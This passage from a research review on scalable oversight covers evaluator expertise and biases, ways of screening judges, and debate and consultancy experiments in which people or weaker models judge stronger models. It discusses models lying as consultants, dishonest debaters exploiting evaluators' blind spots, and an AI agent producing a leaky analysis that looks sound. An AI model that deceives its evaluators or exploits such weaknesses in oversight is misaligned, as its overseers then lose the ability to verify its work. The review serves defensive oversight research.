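*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that researchers still disagree about how much of the effect is regression to the mean. The marking experiment is better evidence for Kruger and Dunning's explanation than the self-estimates are, because it measured how well people judged others' work. On either account, evaluators' opinions of themselves are nearly useless for telling strong evaluators from weak ones. On the grammar test, the two groups scored 79 percentile points apart, but their self-estimates differed by only nine.

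Complete beginners may be more cautious than people who have learned a little. In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning (2018) had people learn to diagnose fictional "zombie diseases" from symptoms. Participants did not start out overconfident, but after a few cases they formed theories about the symptoms, many of them wrong, and their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Later cases contradicted some of these theories, and confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved. A layperson who has just read a debate about hernias is in a similar position to a participant who has seen a few cases, because the debate may teach them enough to form a theory without giving them a chance to find out that it is wrong.

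### Mistakes that come with expertise

Knowing a subject well can also make people miss better answers. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave chess players positions with two solutions, one well known and the other better but less familiar. Many experts found the familiar solution and missed the better one. The presence of the familiar solution reduced their performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were the least affected, so ordinary experts may be more prone to this mistake than exceptional ones.

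*Why good thoughts block better ones*, a related study by the same researchers, tracked players' eye movements. The players reported that they were looking for a better solution, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the one they already had. The familiar idea was directing their attention without their noticing.

An expert who judges a model's answer could make this mistake in two ways. If the model proposes the usual explanation, such as scar tissue after an old operation, the expert may recognise it and stop looking for alternatives, such as a trapped hernia. If the model proposes something unusual and correct, the expert may reject it because a familiar explanation also seems to fit. The chess experiments tested people solving problems, but people judging answers might be more vulnerable, because the model can give them the familiar solution before they have thought of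 any other.

Experts can also misjudge what other people will find difficult. Hinds (1999), in *The curse of expertise*, asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would take over a complex task. The most experienced people made the worst predictions because they underestimated the difficulty, and techniques meant to correct the bias did not help. *The curse of knowledge when predicting others' knowledge* (2023) found that people who studied a set of facts became worse at predicting which of them novices would know. This happened because studying made their own experience a less useful guide and they had nothing better to replace it with, not because they relied on it too much.

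This bias affects the people who design an experiment as much as the people who judge answers in it. An expert who plants an error may think it is too obvious even though no layperson would find it. An honest debater may leave out the one sentence the evaluator needs, as happened in Irving and Askell's debate about complexity theory.

Experts also have the illusion of explanatory depth. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), a later paper with the same title as Hinds's, found that expertise made people more confident that they could explain things in their field. When they wrote full explanations, they were surprised by how little they understood. People with more education generally judged their own understanding accurately, except on topics related to the subject they had studied. A specialist may therefore accept a plausible argument in their own field without checking it because they believe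 they could fill in the missing steps.

### Help that hinders experts

*The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) collects evidence that teaching methods which help novices can hold back more experienced learners. For example, beginners training for electrical work learned more from a circuit diagram with written explanations built into it, while more experienced trainees learned more from the diagram alone. Beginners need the text to make sense of the diagram. People who already understand the diagram still have to read the text and fit it together with what they know, which takes attention away from the task.

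An AI assistant that explains each step of an argument may also help laypeople but hinder specialists. Suppose it raises laypeople's accuracy from 50% to 65% but lowers specialists' accuracy from 85% to 80%, because they spend their time reading explanations of things they already know. Researchers who tested only laypeople would recommend it, even though specialists are more likely to do the supervising when the stakes are high. Most evidence for the expertise reversal effect concerns learning, and the effect may not apply equally to judging, but it is a good reason to test an assistant on both groups.

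*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of AI at work with mixed results. In some, AI helped less experienced workers most, in others it helped experts most, and in others it made experts slower or their work worse. In one study, experienced software developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 20% slower. This shows that experts can be wrong about whether an assistant is helping, but it doesn't test expertise reversal, because the study didn't compare them with novices.

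### Who notices a flaw in an AI system's data analysis

Ma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a flawed answer looked finished. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave their jobs. They used an AI agent that could write and run code. The data did not record who had left, as noted in the instructions, so participants had to construct a substitute.

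When the researchers gave the agent the whole task at once, it made a circular model. It built the substitute labels from the same information it then used to predict them, an error called label leakage. For example, an agent might assume that everyone who works long hours will leave, then use working hours to "predict" who leaves. The resulting model is over 90% accurate on the substitute labels but provides no evidence about who will actually leave.

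Ma and colleagues classified eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' ratings of their own data-science skills and experience. Fifteen participants finished a model.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Finished a model | 6 | 9 |
| Model had label leakage | 4 | 7 |
| Noticed the leakage in their own model | 0 | 0 |

Only two participants, both data scientists, recognised or deliberately avoided label leakage. Since four of the models were sound, at least two people avoided it without realising. The experts understood their own work better on average, scoring 51% on questions about it compared with 22% for the novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. The experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent. One of them gave it to three additional agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

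Asking the AI to check itself did not help. One novice had agents criticise one another, and another asked the agent whether its work met all the requirements. Both handed in complete analyses without discovering the leakage. We would expect this from Goldman's argument about followers if the agents shared a blind spot, but two cases are very little evidence.

Afterwards, participants reviewed a different flawed analysis without AI. More than half of them noticed most of the mistakes visible in the text. For example, 70% objected to leaving out people who had not adopted a software tool. Hardly anyone noticed mistakes that required comparing a statement with the data behind it. For instance, a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, was described as a negative relationship, and none of the 20 participants caught this.

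The time limit probably made the experts look worse. Job applicants had several days for the original version of the task, and an expert who checks everything may not finish in half an hour. Participants who understood their work well completed only 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the others. The difference between experts and novices is also very uncertain because there were so few participants, all from one company and classified by their own ratings. But four of the six experts who finished a model missed a serious flaw, so even this small sample shows that being an expert doesn't guarantee noticing one.

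People's accounts of their own checking were also unreliable. Novices overestimated how closely they would be involved in the work by an average of about one point on a five-point scale, while experts were nearly accurate. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in the result, but their analyses were no better.

### Which mistakes occur at both levels

The table sorts these mistakes by where researchers have found them. It leaves out confirmation bias and over-reliance on AI, which oversight experiments have measured directly.

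| Mistake | Novices | Experts | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating jargon as an explanation | Yes | Not tested | Novices |
| Greatly overestimating one's rank | Yes | Top scorers underestimate it | Novices |
| Becoming overconfident after a little learning | Yes | Does not apply | Novices |
| Missing a better answer because of a familiar one | Only if they know a familiar one | Yes, but less so at the very top | Mainly experts |
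| Underestimating what others find difficult | Less | Yes | Mainly experts |
| Losing performance because of unnecessary help | Rarely | Yes, when learning | Experts |
| Overestimating how well one can explain something | Yes | Yes, in their own field | Both |
| Missing a hidden circular step | Yes | Yes, often | Both |
| Not comparing a statement with its data | Yes | Yes | Both |

None of these studies tested experts supervising a system more capable than they were, so any conclusion about that situation is an inference. A surgeon judging a model that outperforms every surgeon would have an expert's knowledge and habits, but would also face arguments they could not fully follow, as a layperson does today. Nobody knows whether the surgeon would make mostly experts' mistakes or mostly novices' mistakes. The mistakes found in both groups are the most likely to matter because they should occur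 in either case.

Researchers can study those shared mistakes with laypeople, who are cheaper and easier to recruit. They need experts to study fixation, because a layperson who has never heard of scar tissue blocking a bowel can't be misled by its familiarity.

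## Measuring and screening evaluators

Before researchers can compare laypeople with experts, they must decide who belongs in each group. Ma and colleagues used participants' ratings of their own skill, but in Kruger and Dunning's experiments the weakest students rated themselves almost as highly as the strongest did. Other researchers use labels such as "PhD" or "crowdworker" (someone who does small paid tasks online). But two people with the same label can differ greatly in how well they judge a particular kind of answer.

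*PlaylistEval* (2026), a study of AI systems that judge answers about very long videos, hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker needed an approval rate of at least 95%, at least 1,000 approved tasks, an address in one of five mainly English-speaking countries and Amazon's "Masters" qualification. These requirements probably keep out careless workers, but past approvals for all kinds of work are little evidence that someone can tell which of two answers about a video is right.

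"Expert" can be just as vague. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) describes a system that writes literature reviews, which three "domain experts" evaluated. Two were senior doctoral researchers and one was a research scientist. All three had a background in AI, and they judged all 30 topics, including nine outside computer science. An appendix gives these details, and the evaluators weren't asked to verify every technical claim, but anyone who read only the label would probably imagine a specialist for each topic. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, would prevent this misunderstanding by requiring developers who compare a model with experts to state how many there were, how they were recruited, their exact field, and their education or professional experience. However, education and experience are only indirect measures of skill.

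### Credentials, reputation and experience

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested how well experts' standing predicts their accuracy. They ran six workshops for 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants introduced themselves, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions about their field. Their ratings of themselves correlated strongly (0.85) with the ratings others gave them, even in workshops where most participants had just met. The ratings generally rose with experience and, less consistently, with publications and qualifications.

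Experts' reputations were a poor guide to who gave accurate answers. In the first round of questions, the correlation between reputation and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39, where a positive value means that better-regarded experts were more accurate. None of the six correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them. This slightly overstates the case, because each workshop had only five to ten questions, so the accuracy scores were partly luck, and the average of the six correlations, weighted by group size, is about 0.18. Reputation may therefore help predict accuracy, but far too weakly to be useful for choosing between two specialists.

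*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a study in which 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Participants with the title of professor or doctor were not clearly more accurate than the others, and neither were older participants or those who had given expert advice on the reef before. But participants who had published at least one paper or technical report had a better sense of how uncertain their answers were.

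Years of practice can also be a misleading measure of skill. Ericsson (2006), in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, argues that most professionals reach an acceptable standard and then stay there for the rest of their careers. In blind tastings, wine experts are only slightly better than regular wine drinkers at describing and telling apart wines. General physicians even become less accurate at diagnosing heart sounds and X-rays the longer they have been out of training. Ericsson therefore proposed studying people who repeatedly outperform others on representative tasks, which are standardised versions of what people in the field do. For chess, researchers show every player the same positions from masters' games and ask for the best move.

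For an evaluator, the representative task is judging answers. A law exam tests whether someone can solve legal problems, but a sandwiching experiment depends on whether they can tell a good legal argument from a bad one. Researchers who follow Ericsson's advice would give evaluators arguments of known quality and count how often they judge them correctly.

Such tests are rare even where a lot depends on the expert. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined the reports and testimony of 11 expert witnesses in an Australian court case and found information about tested ability for only three. One of the three, a bloodstain specialist, had to classify stains on the witness stand and then conceded that some earlier classifications in the case were wrong.

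### From naive to master

Hoffman (2023), in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, objects to dividing everyone into novices and experts, and instead borrows a scale from medieval craft guilds, which ranked people from novice to master. A fuller version of the scale adds a "naive" level for people who know nothing about the field. The medical examples in the table are illustrative.

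| Level | Meaning | Example in surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Knows nothing about the field | Adult with no medical training |
| Novice | Has had minimal contact with it | Volunteer on a surgical ward |
| Beginner | Has started introductory training | First-year medical student |
| Apprentice | Does the work under supervision | Trainee surgeon |
| Journeyman | Works reliably without supervision | Qualified surgeon |
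| Expert | Is unusually accurate and can handle rare, difficult cases | Surgeon whom colleagues consult |
| Master | Also teaches experts or sets standards | Surgeon who writes national guidelines |

The word "non-expert" could refer to any of the first five levels, and a protocol that works for a trainee surgeon may fail for an adult with no medical training. "Expert" is also often used too loosely. Hoffman complains that researchers apply it to graduate students and to people who have merely done a job for ten years. The ten-year rule came from an average over famous musicians and from research on chess, and years in a job don't measure time spent on the task. Hoffman also criticises *The Curse of Expertise*, the 2016 paper on people who overestimate how well they can explain their field, because some of its "experts" were students who were only familiar with the subject. Its findings may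 apply more to beginners or apprentices than to practising specialists.

To place someone on the scale, Hoffman recommends combining at least two and ideally three of five kinds of evidence: detailed career interviews, professional achievements or licences, performance on familiar tasks, whether colleagues turn to them for help, and analysis of what they know. All five are available for weather forecasters. The forecasters whom Hoffman and colleagues identified as experts had spent more time actually forecasting, knew more, and were right 85% of the time about summer thunderstorms, which are especially hard to predict.

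Performance data often don't exist, however. When American electricity companies wanted to record what their best staff knew before they retired, designing tests for dozens of jobs would have taken too long, so managers named the people everyone went to with a particular problem. Peer ratings failed in Burgman and colleagues' workshops, where people rated strangers after a one-minute introduction, but a colleague who has watched someone rebuild turbines for 20 years has far better evidence. Peer nomination is probably most useful for narrow tasks whose results colleagues can see.

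### Putting ability and difficulty on one scale

A test score depends on the questions as well as the person. Suppose Ana gets 73% on an easy set of questions and Ben gets 50% on a hard set. The Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, allows researchers to compare them. It gives the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If the easy questions have a difficulty of −1 and the hard ones a difficulty of +1, Ana's ability is 0 and Ben's is 1. The equation also predicts how each would do on the other's questions.

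| | Easy questions (−1) | Hard questions (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (ability 0) | 73% | 27% |
| Ben (ability 1) | 88% | 50% |

Ben is more able despite the lower score. Researchers don't know the difficulties in advance, so they estimate abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make everyone's answers most likely. The sets must have some questions or people in common, because otherwise a high score could mean either an easy set or an able group. The equation depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point is arbitrary. Elo ratings in chess use an equation of the same form, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty.

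The estimates also need a lot of data. If Ana and Ben each answered 20 questions, the standard error of each ability estimate would be about 0.5, and a difference of 1 between them could well be due to chance.

Guessing causes a further problem. When a question is far too hard for someone, the Rasch model puts their chance of success close to zero, but anyone who guesses between two options is right half the time. Researchers can add a minimum, g, for the success rate from guessing:

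P(correct) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

With g = 0.5, a person whose ability matches the question's difficulty answers correctly 75% of the time. This version is more realistic for the two-answer questions common in debate experiments.

Both versions also assume that a single number can describe a person's ability. Gor, Daumé and colleagues, in *Do great minds think alike?*, used a more flexible version to analyse over 300,000 quiz answers from 155 people and about 70 AI systems. They found distinct patterns of strength across areas of knowledge and types of reasoning. An evaluator and a model with the same overall score could therefore be good at different questions, so the evaluator would be able to answer some that the model can't.

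### Evaluators who accept too much or too little

Accuracy also treats two different mistakes as equal: accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one. Signal detection theory measures them separately. Suppose a lenient evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, while a strict evaluator accepts 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, both evaluators are 70% accurate:

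lenient: (90 + 50) / 2 = 70
strict: (60 + 80) / 2 = 70

Researchers can describe each evaluator with two numbers:

sensitivity = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

criterion = −½ × [z(share of correct answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Sensitivity measures how well the evaluator distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. The criterion is negative for an evaluator who tends to accept answers and positive for one who tends to reject them.

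| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1.28 | 1.09 |
| Criterion | −0.64 | +0.29 |
| Accuracy if 50% of answers are correct | 70% | 70% |
| Flawed answers accepted per 1,000 | 250 | 100 |
| Accuracy if 90% of answers are correct | 86% | 62% |
| Flawed answers accepted per 1,000 | 50 | 20 |

The lenient evaluator always accepts two and a half times as many flawed answers as the strict one, but it looks far more accurate when the model is usually right. Which evaluator is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the model is right 90% of the time, then out of every 1,000 answers the strict evaluator rejects 360 correct ones and the lenient evaluator rejects 90. The strict evaluator therefore rejects 270 more correct answers to keep out 30 more flawed ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a flawed answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting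 a correct one. That is unlikely for a recipe but could easily be true for code that controls a power station.

The first experiment in Recchia and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* is a real example. Each of 192 people answered four questions after talking to a model that had answered three of them correctly and one incorrectly. Participants were right 71% of the time overall, but their accuracy fell from about 82% when the model's original answer was correct to 38% (72 of 192 cases) when it was wrong. Treated as a single evaluator, they had a sensitivity of about 0.6, half that of the lenient evaluator above, and were just as inclined to accept. The 38% overstates their ability to catch the model's errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation.

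Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers were not significantly more accurate overall, but separating the two kinds of case also showed that they did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

### Measuring consistency without an answer key

All these measures require known answers, which researchers lack on fuzzy tasks such as judging research advice. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure that does not need them, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) ratio. They reasoned that a good judge responds differently to different cases and similarly when the same case comes up again:

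CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance between a person's ratings of different cases, and inconsistency is the variance between repeated ratings of the same case. Both are mean squares from a standard analysis of variance. In this invented example, three evaluators rate three research plans twice each, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Evaluator | Good plan | Mediocre plan | Bad plan | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
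|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80, 84 | 50, 54 | 20, 24 | 1,800 | 8 | 225 |
| Erratic | 70, 50 | 40, 60 | 50, 30 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Impressed by length | 20, 24 | 50, 54 | 80, 84 | 1,800 | 8 | 225 |

The erratic evaluator's ratings of one plan vary as much as their ratings of different plans, so the low ratio is deserved. But the evaluator who likes long plans scores as high as the careful one, despite giving the best rating to the bad plan, which happens to be the longest. The known weakness of the ratio is that anyone who consistently judges by the wrong feature will get a high score. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* gives the example of an astrologer, who may reason consistently and eloquently without predicting anything.

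The ratio may not detect expertise either. On mental arithmetic and golf putting, where the right result is known, people with higher ratios tend to be more accurate. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in various weather scenarios, and in the first study the three groups' ratios did not differ significantly. Flying may not improve this kind of judgement, or the ratio may miss the improvement, and it is hard to tell which without correct answers. Researchers can reasonably exclude an evaluator for a low ratio, but a high ratio is not enough reason to trust one. They should also leave time between the two ratings, because an evaluator who remembers the first will look more consistent than they are.

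### Superjudges

An evaluator can be right because they know the subject or because they weigh arguments well. Suppose Priya, a paralegal, answers 75% of contract law questions correctly without help and 80% after reading debates about them. Tom, who has no legal training, goes from 50% to 75%. Priya is still more accurate, but reading the debates removed half of Tom's errors and only a fifth of hers, so Tom may be the better judge of arguments. The difference matters because knowledge of contract law will not help anyone supervise a system that knows more law than any lawyer, whereas skill at weighing arguments might.

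*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate could improve evaluators' judgement only if they are above some threshold of ability, where they would reward honest arguments. Below that threshold, debaters would learn to exploit the evaluators' mistakes, and debate would make their judgement worse. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, and the threshold might vary from question to question. If it exists, choosing slightly better evaluators could decide whether debate works. Irving and Askell hoped researchers could find or train "superjudges" good enough to make debate reliable.

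Forecasting offers a precedent for screening evaluators by their measured accuracy. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the researchers picked the most accurate 2% each year, called them "superforecasters" and put them into teams for the following year. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of Tetlock's book on the project reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. About 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status, which would be very unlikely if they had only been lucky.

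Selection was not the only cause of their success. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, also credit training, teamwork and better ways of combining forecasts. Working in elite teams may have helped the superforecasters stay ahead in their second year. The forum post *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* accepts that superforecasters are real, but argues that they differ most from other people in how often they update their forecasts. An evaluator who reads a finished debate and gives one verdict has no chance to update. Still, Atanasov (2023) cites evidence that forecasters' skill may matter more than how researchers collect or combine their forecasts. If judging is similar, oversight researchers who compare protocols but recruit whoever is available may be neglecting the more important choice of who judges.

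Irving and Askell ask whether good judges can be identified, whether judging ability transfers between domains, and whether people can learn it. Transfer is the most important of these for oversight. If the best judges of legal debates are no better than anyone else at judging debates about chemistry, we have little reason to expect them to cope with unfamiliar arguments from a much more capable system. Irving and Askell note that skill at evaluating arguments might transfer even though knowledge often doesn't.

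Two studies offer indirect evidence about such a general skill. Recchia and colleagues gave participants four reasoning tests. Accuracy in the main experiment correlated with numeracy (0.25) and logical deduction (0.15), but not significantly with the other two tests. These figures probably understate the relationship, because each participant answered only four questions in the experiment. If true accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points across people, even a perfect measure of it would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with their scores on four questions.

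*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) used item response theory to analyse data from 667 people and found that the ability to solve problems with an AI model is distinct from the ability to solve them alone. People who were better at understanding others' perspectives did better with AI, but not alone. Researchers who screen evaluators only on unaided problem-solving could therefore miss some of the best candidates. However, people who work well with a helpful model may not be good at catching a deceptive one.

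A direct test would have the same people judge many debates in each of several domains where their unaided accuracy is close to chance, so that knowledge could not explain their success. Researchers would choose the top judges in one domain and check whether they also outperformed the other judges in the remaining domains. Recchia and colleagues' participants saw one question from each of four topics, which is far too few.

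### A screening procedure

Researchers who want to test debate on contract law with evaluators who know little about it should publish their rules for excluding participants before collecting any data. Otherwise, they could try several rules and keep the one that gives the best result. Recchia and colleagues published their exclusion rules in advance. They excluded people who spent less than two minutes per question on average or misunderstood too much of the instructions, and recruited replacements until they had 192 participants.

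The researchers then give every recruit a pre-test, using questions that will not appear in the experiment. One part measures knowledge, using contract law questions that recruits answer without help. The other measures skill at judging, using short debates from unrelated fields. The pre-test has to be long, because on four questions with two options each, someone who guesses has a 31% chance of getting at least three right. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, only 6% of guessers pass, but 39% of people whose true accuracy is 70% fail.

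In the experiment itself, evaluators answer each question before they see anything from the model, because an average from the pre-test can't show which questions a particular evaluator already knew. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, these first answers were right 55% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, confirming that the participants were weaker. But answering first may make people reluctant to change their answers. Researchers can check for this by letting some evaluators skip the first answer.

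An "unaided" evaluator must now also work without another AI system. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) excluded 63 of 1,256 participants from one experiment for using external tools. Experts need the same checks as crowdworkers. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) recruited 202 neuroscientists and dropped 31, some for failing simple attention checks and others for admitting they had cheated.

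Every exclusion also changes the result. Researchers may want to remove people who know too much, as Bowman and colleagues did with two high scorers. If 200 evaluators all guess on a 20-question pre-test with two options per question, and the researchers keep only those with ten or fewer correct answers, the remaining group will average 42.5% on the pre-test because the lucky guessers were removed. The same group will average 50% on new questions. If the researchers treated the pre-test score as unaided accuracy, a useless protocol would appear to add 7.5 percentage points. They need to measure unaided accuracy again on the questions used in the experiment.

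Removing weak evaluators distorts the result in the opposite direction. People who rush are probably the most likely to accept whatever the model says, so excluding them makes oversight look better than it would be at a company that hired similar workers and kept them all. A minimum time can also affect two protocols differently. A two-minute minimum excludes a careless person who has nothing to read, but keeps an equally careless one who has to get through two long arguments. And if researchers screen evaluators by how often they agree with the majority, they may remove the only person who notices an error. Irving and Askell warned that any filter for good judges could bias the choice of judges in ways like these. Researchers should therefore report results for everyone they recruited as well as for those they kept.

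## Four ways to make the evaluator weaker than the model

Screening shows how able evaluators are, but a sandwiching experiment also needs them to be worse at the task than the model. Researchers have created this gap by hiding information from evaluators, limiting their time, recruiting people from outside the field, or using a weaker model as the evaluator. Each method deprives the evaluator of something different, so a protocol that makes up for one weakness may not help with another.

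### Hiding information

The best-known debate experiments use stories that the evaluator can't read. Michael and colleagues took questions from QuALITY about science-fiction stories averaging 28,000 characters. The debaters had the whole story, while the evaluator saw only their arguments and any passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, with up to 250 of them quoted from the story. By the end of an average debate, the evaluator had seen 3.5% of the story.

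The evaluators couldn't know facts about an unfamiliar piece of fiction in advance, so they started with almost no idea of the answer. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each of the two answers a probability between 45% and 55%. They were right 84% of the time after debates between skilled human debaters and 74% after consultancies. Some of the questions were faulty or arguable, so the researchers estimated that even perfect evaluators would agree with the answer key only about 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore recovered (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50) = 0.80 of the gap between 50% and that maximum, and consultancy recovered 0.56.

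Evaluators also had to say how sure they were, and the researchers scored them by the formula

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (extra rounds requested)

An evaluator who stops immediately and gives both answers 50% scores −1. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy, so evaluators in consultancies would have done better by always answering 50%, even though they were right 74% of the time. The formula penalises confident mistakes heavily, and an evaluator who gives the correct answer a probability of only 5% scores −4.3. Evaluators can therefore choose the right answer quite often while their confidence remains a poor guide to which verdicts to trust.

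When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage, with 78% accuracy compared with 80% for consultancy. A consultancy baseline is a demanding comparison only if the consultant can lie well, and GPT-4 lied badly. Evaluators were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer as a consultant, and only 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived evaluators 40% of the time.

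In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used more persuasive models. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one a model rated most convincing. This time, both human and model evaluators did better with debate than with consultancy.

| Evaluators and debaters | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
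|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael) | About 50% | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael) | About 50% | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan) | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |
| Models judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Much of this benefit seems to come from the quotations. Khan and colleagues found that model evaluators did worse when debaters could argue but not quote. They did better with quotations alone than with both quotations and argument, because free argument helped the dishonest side. Of 16 human evaluators who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. When people misjudged a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot, and an evaluator who had never seen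 the story could not tell.

Being able to question the debaters did not change people's accuracy. In Irving and Askell's debate about complexity theory, by contrast, the evaluator misunderstood the question and needed someone to notice. Someone who lacks only the text of a story can usually understand a question about it, so there is less for a conversation to clear up.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes tests of debate in which no information is hidden from the evaluator. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and four models served as evaluators, on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters could see an article. In five others, including mathematics, logic and GPQA, the evaluators had the same information as the debaters. The table compares debate with the evaluator answering the question directly.

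| Evaluator | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

When nothing was hidden, debate helped only one evaluator, GPT-3.5, and one result at p = 0.037 among four comparisons could easily be due to chance. On the hidden-article tasks, every evaluator did best when it could read the article, so even the weak models had the skill to answer and lacked only the text.

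The researchers also read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini Pro 1.5, the evaluator, had misjudged. In 11 of them, it had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw. A debater can supply a quotation that the evaluator lacks, but pointing out a flaw doesn't help if the evaluator can't follow the reasoning.

These models are now far out of date, and their scores don't show how well current models judge debates. But the experiments with people used hidden text too, so the high scores in those experiments may also depend on the evaluators having the skill to answer.

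### Limiting time

A time limit lets evaluators see the text but not read it properly. The hard questions in QuALITY were designed around such a limit. Michael and colleagues report that people with 45 seconds to look at the story answered fewer than half of these questions correctly, while people with unlimited time got 89% right. As with GPQA Diamond, choosing questions by how people scored on them exaggerates the difference between the two groups.

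In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran two experiments in which human debaters argued over QuALITY questions for evaluators with limited time. Debates lasted one round in one experiment and two in the other. Kenton and colleagues report that neither format significantly improved the evaluators' accuracy.

One possible reason is that the debates were too short. In a single round, nobody can answer a false argument. Michael and colleagues let their human evaluators decide when to stop, and the evaluators had stopped after one round in a quarter of the debates they misjudged. However, Khan and colleagues' model evaluators were most accurate after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Extra rounds may help people more than models, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

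The time limit may also be responsible. An evaluator who has a minute with the story may be able to find the relevant page, and reading the debaters' arguments takes time away from that search. The arguments therefore have to be more useful than the reading they replace, which isn't true for an evaluator who can't see the story. If this explanation is right, debate should help more as the text gets longer, because the evaluator's own search becomes less likely to succeed. Researchers could test this by using the same questions with stories of different lengths.

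A failure to find a significant improvement also doesn't rule out a small benefit, because the experiments may have been too small to detect one. However, a benefit as large as the one Khan and colleagues found with hidden stories would have been hard to miss.

Time limits let the same people serve as both non-experts and experts, which may be why Bowman and colleagues used one for their short-story questions. People only need more time to become experts on a story, so researchers don't have to recruit specialists or wonder whether the two groups differ in some other way.

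Limiting the evaluator's time also models a real problem. A supervisor who has to approve a million lines of code may be able to understand any line but not have time to read them all. A protocol that helps hurried readers in an experiment could help this supervisor by directing them to the lines that matter. The experiment would provide much weaker evidence about whether the protocol helps with code that the supervisor could not understand even with a year to read it.

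### Recruiting people from outside the field

People from outside a field can fail even when they have all the information and can take their time, as the non-experts who attempted GPQA did. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 non-experts for five experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in normal organisms.

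In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read one debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In the consultancy condition, participants questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements. The researchers told participants not to use the internet, chatbots or books. The published percentages imply these counts:

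| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right answers abandoned | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

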